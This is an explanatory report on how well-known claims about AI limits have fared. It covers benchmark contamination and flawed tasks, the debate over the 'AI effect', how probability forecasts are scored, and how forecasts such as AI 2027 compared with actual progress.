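| LeCun's dishwasher, 2024 | Robots can't learn it "like any 10-year-old" | No score | Not yet | 2.7+ | |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | Saturation | 8% | Not yet; 74.2% with tools | 1.9+ | |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | About 85% | Single digits | Early 2026, Gemini Deep Think | 0.9 | Success without practice on similar puzzles |
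| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Human efficiency | Below 1% | 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 0.5 | Success in open-ended settings |
| Riemann hypothesis, 1859 | A proof | None | 2026, Alpöge and Claude | 167 | Research without human guidance |

### Have the intervals become shorter?

The median time between a limit being set and being passed is about 12 years for limits set before 2015, 2.6 years for those set between 2018 and 2022, and about eight months for the two ARC tests set since 2025. These figures exclude the Riemann hypothesis because there were no computers to attempt it when it was posed in 1859.

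Part of this fall is unavoidable because a test from 2025 can't yet have taken five years to pass, so the newest entries can only include quick passes. Counting each unpassed limit in the table as lasting at least as long as it has so far helps to correct for this, and raises the median for 2018–2022 to 3.5 years. For limits set since 2024, the median is at least 1.4 years but could end up much longer, depending on how soon a robot can fill a dishwasher, which is one of the unpassed limits.

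Comparing tests by the same designers removes some of the differences between entries. The first ARC test lasted five years, the second under one year and the third about six months, although the designers were trying to make each version harder. Developers had a head start on ARC-AGI-2 because it kept the first test's format, but ARC-AGI-3 changed the format. SuperGLUE, by contrast, lasted about six months longer than its predecessor, GLUE.

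The recent evidence also depends heavily on ARC, because without it the table has no passed test from after 2022. Humanity's Last Exam gives some independent support, since its best score rose by 66 percentage points in 22 months. By comparison, MMLU's best score rose by 43 points in about two and a half years, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But models couldn't use tools on MMLU, and a point on one exam may not represent the same progress as a point on another.

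The choice of pass mark affects the results just as much. If Dreyfus's entry were about beating the world champion rather than an amateur, it would have lasted 31 years instead of two, and the median for the oldest group would rise from about 12 years to 18. AI systems had already passed ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025 if the pass mark is 53%, the score that the LessWrong post suggests for people. If ARC-AGI-3 required a human-level score in the standard set-up, it would still be open, because Astra's 62.7% is below that level.

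People also tend to remember predictions that failed better than ones that held. LeCun's table prediction is famous because it failed so quickly. Someone who said in 2022 that robots would still be bad at laundry in 2026 was right, but few people quote them. Lists like Marcus's are fairer evidence because they recorded both hard and easy items before anyone knew which ones AI would manage.

Epoch AI's capability index, which doesn't depend on famous predictions, shows a similar trend to the ARC series. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without such reasoning. However, the index is of little use for predicting how long the kitchen limits will last.

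## Does passing the tests show that the limits were never real?

By December 2026, AI systems had passed 13 of 16 well-known limits, from amateur chess to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people think that critics stop calling an ability "intelligence" once machines achieve it. Others think that many of the tests could be passed without the ability they were meant to measure, so passing them proved little. Each explanation fits only some of the cases.

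### The AI effect

The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that once a machine can solve a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. This is now called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the best-known statement of it in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but his *CV* gives the original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He reasoned that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

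As an argument about the record, the AI effect runs like this:

1. Before any machine could do a certain task, people agreed that it needed intelligence.
2. A machine did the task.
3. People then changed their minds about the task only because a machine had done it.
4. So they had no good reason to change their minds, and the machine has the intelligence they said it lacked.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with a friend of the writer making this case. The friend suggests that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's AI systems humanlike if they could have tried them. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, is harsher about critics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success", which it calls dogma. Chen and colleagues instead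 propose three tiers of evidence, which Johnson summarises for the University of California as conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discovery. They think leading models already meet the first two.

Experimental evidence on the AI effect supports only part of the argument. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked about 800 people to read an article about either AI or trees, then rate how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more weight to traits such as personality, morality and relationships. The psychologists had also expected them to give less weight to logic and language, but they did not. People seem to have added new criteria without withdrawing the old ones. The study also asked about being human, which isn't quite the same as being intelligent.

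### Tests that did not need the ability

The rival argument blames the tests:

1. Nobody can measure a broad ability such as common sense directly, so researchers choose a narrower task to stand for it.
2. A system passes the narrower task.
3. The same system fails at other tasks that need the broad ability.
4. So the narrower task did not need the ability, and researchers are right to replace it.

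Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Any benchmark for something as vague as language understanding is also a finite collection that somebody chose. Raji and colleagues accept that such collections are useful but object to treating a high score as evidence of general ability.

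The two arguments differ mainly in their third step, so we should look for a reason to doubt the test that doesn't depend on a machine having passed it. We have such a reason for chess, because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

The systems that passed the Winograd schemas by 2019 had trained on this kind of pronoun question, as *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used stricter scoring that marked each pair of near-identical sentences together. Under that scoring, popular language models without special training on such questions did no better than chance, so most of the apparent progress had come from training on the task.

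But that result concerns the models of 2021. Current agents carry out long written instructions, which would be very hard if they could not identify what "it" refers to. The 2019 pass was weak evidence of common sense, but later models acquired much of the ability.

The timing of a critic's objection also matters. Marcus (2017) rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because a program could pass it "for the wrong reasons", by fooling people for a short time. The objection came years before chatbots could sustain a long, useful conversation, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards.

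LeCun's table question is a better case for the AI effect, because he offered it as an example of knowledge about the physical world. Someone who now says the question never required such knowledge needs to name a related question that models still get wrong. Handling a plate is a different ability from predicting where it will go, so a robot that drops plates isn't enough.

The rival argument doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians wanted a proof for its own sake, not as a proxy for something else. It wouldn't apply to a robot that reliably cleaned a kitchen either.

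### Four ways to raise a score without the ability

Benchmark scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the ability the benchmarks are meant to measure. Recent audits of coding tests have measured several of these reasons.

A model may pass a test because its training data contained the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source projects, in which a model must fix a bug and pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact task wording for some tasks.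 Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID number. If memory explained all 31 solutions, it would have added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. It includes any use of knowledge about the test during training, such as practising on similar questions. The paper does not class this as cheating, but such training makes comparisons between models misleading. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. As released, the models ranked differently on different benchmarks, even on those meant to measure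 similar skills. The rankings agreed much better when every model got the same practice for a benchmark before taking it, so unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement.

Flawed tasks can raise or lower a benchmark score. On SWE-Bench Pro, where about 30% of tasks are broken, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. A model can pass a broken task with an incomplete fix if the tests don't check all the requested work. OpenAI found this fault in 4.1% of tasks with the help of AI agents, while human reviewers found it in 9.4%. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but has since retracted the recommendation.

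OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all ones an earlier model had struggled with, and found that 59.4% (about 82) were faulty. Most of the flaws made correct answers fail, so a flawless programmer with no memory of the answers might score only about 84%.

Finally, test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much of what makes work useful. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, because the code was badly written, broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. After METR adjusted for this,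 the acceptance rate for the AI changes was still 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

METR does not treat this gap as a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also produced many changes that were good enough to use, so their ability was real, though lower than the benchmark scores suggested.

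### What Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks can establish

Benchmarks have guided AI research surprisingly well if their scores are this unreliable. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt tries to explain why in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test questions secret, but they put them online and competed on them for years.

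Hardt answers that the ranking of models is much more reliable than their scores. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different collection of the same size, called ImageNot, from messy web data. They retrained the best-known ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, and the ranking stayed the same. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes another check, in which researchers created a new ImageNet test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

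Koyejo therefore compares a benchmark to a compass, which can show researchers the direction of progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A claim that AI has reached the human score requires more than a direction, because it depends on the exact level. A model that beats the human score by two points could fall well below it on new questions, unless people found those harder too.

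*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split for training and testing, a scoring rule and a public ranking. None of these connects the score to a broader ability such as common sense. Researchers have to argue for that connection separately, and the question of whether it exists is called construct validity.

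Hardt says language models have weakened even the rankings. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, so a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". Rankings that combine many tasks are also unstable, because adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones. And the best models are starting to surpass the people who mark their answers. Using another model as the judge helps little. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt still thinks researchers can fix benchmarks, and one proposed fix is to give every model equal practice.

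The equal-practice study also supports the reply to sceptics that systems that improve on one test usually improve on new ones too. In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues found that once the models had practised equally, a single underlying factor accounted for nearly all the differences in their scores. If developers had only been preparing models for separate tests, the scores should have been much less correlated. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 also supports this reply, because its games looked nothing like the earlier ARC puzzles.

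This reply is convincing for work on a computer, with two reservations. The single factor appears after each model has been trained for each test, and a laboratory may have no similar training task for the job it wants done. The 24 tests were also language benchmarks, so they can't show whether the same factor would help a robot load a dishwasher.

### Will the remaining limits fall because earlier ones did?

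The argument that the next limit will fall because past ones did works only if the limits people remember are a fair sample of all the limits anyone has set.

The 16 famous limits are probably not typical of all the limits people have set. AI systems have passed 13 of them (81%), but Koyejo cites a 2026 study of widely used benchmarks which found that close to half no longer separate the leading models. The difference could arise because people forget the limits that still stand. Suppose that people set 100 limits and AI systems passed 50. If writers mention four in five of the passed limits but only one in five of the others, readers will hear of 40 that were passed and 10 that were not, a pass rate of 80%. The comparison is rough, because saturating a benchmark isn't quite the same as passing a limit. Many of the benchmarks that still separate the models are also new, and could soon stop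 doing so.

Designers also build tests to be slightly too hard for current systems, because a test on which every system scores zero or 100% can't rank them. *Language model benchmark*, an online reference article, notes that designers often write deliberately difficult tests once models score near the top on the old ones, and that these stay difficult only until better models appear. Systems may keep passing such tests, but that doesn't mean they will overcome much larger limits.

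Some promises about AI have also failed. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years and calls Minsky clearly overoptimistic. It would be the same mistake to argue from such cases that the next promise will fail too.

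A better argument compares a remaining limit with past limits of the same kind. Many of the limits that fell quickly were on tasks that a computer could mark in seconds, so a developer could let a model attempt them millions of times. The same is true of a new set of grid puzzles, so the record gives strong reason to expect models to solve it. Each attempt at a chemistry experiment might take a week, use up materials and end in disagreement about what the measurements mean. The record is therefore much weaker evidence that models will learn to run such experiments, although it doesn't show that the limit will last.

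### Limits on present systems, on methods and in principle

"AI cannot do this" can mean that no present system can do it, that no system built by a certain method can, or that no machine ever could. The evidence needed to refute the claim depends on which of these the speaker means.

| Limit | Example | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| On present systems | No agent available today can run a laboratory unaided for a month | An agent available today doing so repeatedly | A better agent doing so next year |
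| On a method | A model trained only on text cannot learn how objects move when pushed | A text-only model predicting this in many new situations | A model that also trained on images |
| In principle | No machine could sensibly answer whatever people said to it | A machine of any design doing so | A few rehearsed answers |

Most of the limits people described in the AI systems of their day were real at the time, including the one Dreyfus described in amateur chess. If a later system passes the test, that shows the limit was temporary, but gives no reason to think it never existed.

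Limits on a method are harder to judge, because developers often get past them by changing the method. Models that answer immediately may well have faced a real limit on the first ARC puzzles, but it stopped mattering once companies trained models to reason at length. Outsiders can't test LeCun's claim about what text alone can teach without knowing exactly what a model trained on, which companies rarely disclose.

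Claims about what machines can do in principle are much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* traces the idea of the test to René Descartes, who argued in 1637 that a machine made to resemble a person could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. Chatbots have refuted this as a claim about behaviour.

Some philosophical claims are not about behaviour. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that computers only do what people know how to order them to do, so they are not thinking, whatever feats they perform. No test result could refute that view. But the view also doesn't predict which feats computers will manage, so it could be correct even if a robot ran a laboratory.

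The firmest limits in principle are mathematical. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and better AI won't change that. Nobody has a comparable proof about laboratory work. Human chemists are physical systems that can do this work, so a limit in principle on AI doing it is unlikely.

### What a fair goalpost needs

A fair statement of an AI limit specifies the ability, a test set before anyone attempts it, and a date. LeCun's prediction specified an ability but no date or agreed test. Marcus and Brundage's bet has a date and a pass mark, though its judges will have to decide what counts as a "Pulitzer-caliber" book.

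The test material should also be new. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) recommends competitions because they can guard against leaked answers. If all entrants receive new tasks at the same time, none can have trained on them. But renewing competitions is expensive, and good tasks are scarce. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests of the best models.

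One goalpost for full agency in chemistry might be an agent that can improve unfamiliar reactions without human direction by the end of 2028. Outside chemists would choose ten reactions and keep them secret until the test began. The agent would have a month, a fixed budget and a laboratory for each reaction, and the organisers would hide one fault in the laboratory, such as a drifting sensor. The agent would have to buy its own supplies, find the fault and match the yield of an experienced chemist with the same time and equipment. The rules would also specify the software around the model, since it can change a score as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

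If an agent had to complete at least nine of ten reactions to pass, one with a 50% chance of completing each reaction would pass about 1% of the time, and one with a 95% chance would pass about 91% of the time. Anyone who thinks an agent could pass without real skill in chemistry should say so before the trial starts and propose a harder reaction.

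## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, most forecasters who answered precise questions about AI have expected slower progress than occurred. The most famous failed predictions, however, overestimated progress, claiming that within a few years machines would take over a profession or drive a car anywhere. A fair comparison has to account for the probabilities forecasters assigned, because if an event happened, someone who gave it a 10% chance was less wrong than someone who ruled it out.

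### Scoring a probability forecast

The Brier score is a common way to do this. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

For example, a 2022 tournament asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had given it 2.3%. The experts' Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' is 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

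The Brier score hardly separates the two groups, although the experts thought the outcome nearly four times as likely. A logarithmic score, which is −ln p for an event that happens, separates them more clearly, at 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the other group. It also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

Under both scoring rules, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying so, and a worse 0.25 from saying 10% to look cautious. But a single bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times.

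### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Their forecasts for that date were also too low on MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test (57.1% against an actual 67.5%), and slightly too low on a video-recognition test. They were too high on the fourth benchmark, which uses images altered to fool the model.

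Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the forecast deadline. Had Google published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the following year's result still suggests that forecasters were too cautious, since the best score had reached 69.6% by then, compared with an original forecast of about 21%.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) evaluates the second round, in which Steinhardt also made forecasts. The 69.6% on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the 86.4% on MMLU at the 66th, so both results were well within the expected range. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their predictions. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd probably benefited from forecasting after Minerva came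 out, but that can't be the whole explanation for their accuracy, because Hypermind's forecasters had the same advantage.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers when the institute analyzed the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the AI questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
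|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. This ratio exaggerates the experts' advantage because a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others, so the four results are not fully independent. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

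Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead may therefore be a poor reason to trust someone's forecast of when AI will reach full agency.

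### Better forecasts for 2025

Forecasts were more accurate when people who follow AI closely predicted a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. They were not a typical group, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
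|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
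| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The one benchmark they overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, where the faulty tasks that OpenAI later found may have put 88% out of reach.

The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, since the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

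The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

### How the forecasts for 2026 are doing

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compares 18 months of progress with forecasts from several groups, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

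Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. The table includes two of the panel's forecasts, from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The other rows come from Todd.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
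|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| FrontierMath | Todd, 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Median expert, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July |
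| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had also been sceptical and gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, partly out of a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new insights.

The programming result looks more dramatic than it was. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2 solved five of them, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. AI systems as a group therefore improved from three problems to five, while the best single score rose from 7% to 33%.

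A count made in October is also biased toward finding underestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in any month but can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue, for example, may still turn out too high. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, which had already reached nearly three times Todd's forecast by September.

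Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of progress in percentage points. When a benchmark is new, a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can be part of a fast trend.

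### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the year

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, but Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked too low within weeks. On 14 January Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra went higher to allow for a possible acceleration, giving a median of 24 hours and a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours.

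In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after the previous leader. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra then guessed on the blog Planned Obsolescence that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could be measured.

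That revision may have gone too far. In November, the press reported a horizon of about one work week, or 40 hours, which would be at the top of the January range and well below 100 hours. The 40-hour figure is rough, so the January forecast may yet prove reasonable.

### A bet on forecasting itself

Some forecasts have concerned AI's own ability to forecast. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up on the institute's own test.

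Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human results dated from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) uses newer human data. It reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI. Even so, Cowen was much closer than Silver.

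### How far behind is *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and then becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The project included many numerical predictions so that it could check them later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how long each change took with how long the scenario allowed. For instance, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. The rise took about six months, until October, so it happened at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

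In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions in its AI 2027 scenario was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, two years of progress in the scenario would take about three. Results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

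The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which line is used for comparison. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown on a graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. It ran at 104% of the pace that the project's April 2025 model gives when its authors plot it correctly.

By August the project's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise probably came from new data, such as revenue. Todd notes that *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the project had also removed some old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest. So the rise alone doesn't show that reality was catching up with the scenario.

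The predictions about governments and public opinion were less accurate. In the scenario, China had merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026 and was giving them most of its new chips, but nothing like this seems to have happened. The biggest numerical error in the scenario was greatly overestimating how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem. The 421 survey respondents made the same mistake.

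An overall pace of 70–90% is still a very good result for a scenario that many people thought extreme. Its authors wrote it as the single most likely course of events, not as their median forecast, and most of them expected the same milestones later.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forty-one years after that deadline, robots still can't reliably load a dishwasher. Simon's chess prediction needed only a better program and a faster computer to come true, while this one also required machines that could cook, nurse patients and fix plumbing.

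Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Programs did become good at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan, but a radiologist also has to decide which scan to order, compare it with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Since training takes about a decade, hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice would be short of radiologists now.

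Driverless cars were late for a different reason. A car that handles nearly every journey is good enough for a demonstration, but a company that runs a million of them will meet rare dangerous situations every day. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, and has since had to extend it city by city. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

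Company leaders have made similar mistakes about software. The AI Forecast Ledger also lists as missed Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by the end of that year. Both look early rather than absurd, which fits Todd's rule of six to 18 months. Anthropic's official forecast can soon be checked too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 the company said it expected AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

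Lists of missed deadlines can make optimism look like the only forecasting error, because they leave out events that happened earlier than predicted. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 entries, nearly all of them too optimistic. Such a list would not include the AI researchers who expected a major mathematical result in about 2054, though their predicted date was decades too late.

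### The jump that Ryan Greenblatt did not see in 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought AI companies might greatly expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. He thought this could produce a sudden jump, possibly to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which came out that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

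In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the long-run rate of every 210 days. Greenblatt thought the speed-up might be a one-off and expected the length to double every 170 days over the next two years.

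Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark about six months later. A 170-day doubling time starting from GPT-5 would have given less than five hours by then. Greenblatt had expected too much progress by August and then too little by February. Cotra may have erred in the opposite order, forecasting too low and then too high. Each changed their forecast substantially after one new model, although METR's estimates for single models are very uncertain.

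### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate deployment?

These cases suggest that people underestimate AI on defined tests and overestimate it in the world. But the low forecasts come mostly from surveys, while the high ones come from famous individuals, some of whom had products to sell, so the difference might be due to who made the forecasts.

The 2022 tournament helps to separate these explanations, because the same groups forecast both kinds of change. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated it on new energy technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These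 energy forecasts weren't about AI, but they show that unbiased judges can overestimate how quickly companies will build and install new equipment.

Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because it measures what customers pay for AI in the world, yet forecasters underestimated it for both 2025 and 2026. They also slightly underestimated how much work people would do with AI's help, expecting 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected the effects on total economic output and employment to be small by now, so those effects don't fit either half of the pattern.

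Forecasts haven't always underestimated AI progress. Forecasters overestimated test scores on altered images in 2022, and the 2025 survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their overall view of progress "just right".

It is more accurate to divide the cases by how much has to change apart from the model. A company can give its staff a better model in an afternoon, so sales can grow as fast as capabilities do. A robotaxi service needs cars, depots, permits and a very low rate of serious mistakes. To replace radiologists, hospitals would have to reorganise their work and settle who is liable for errors.

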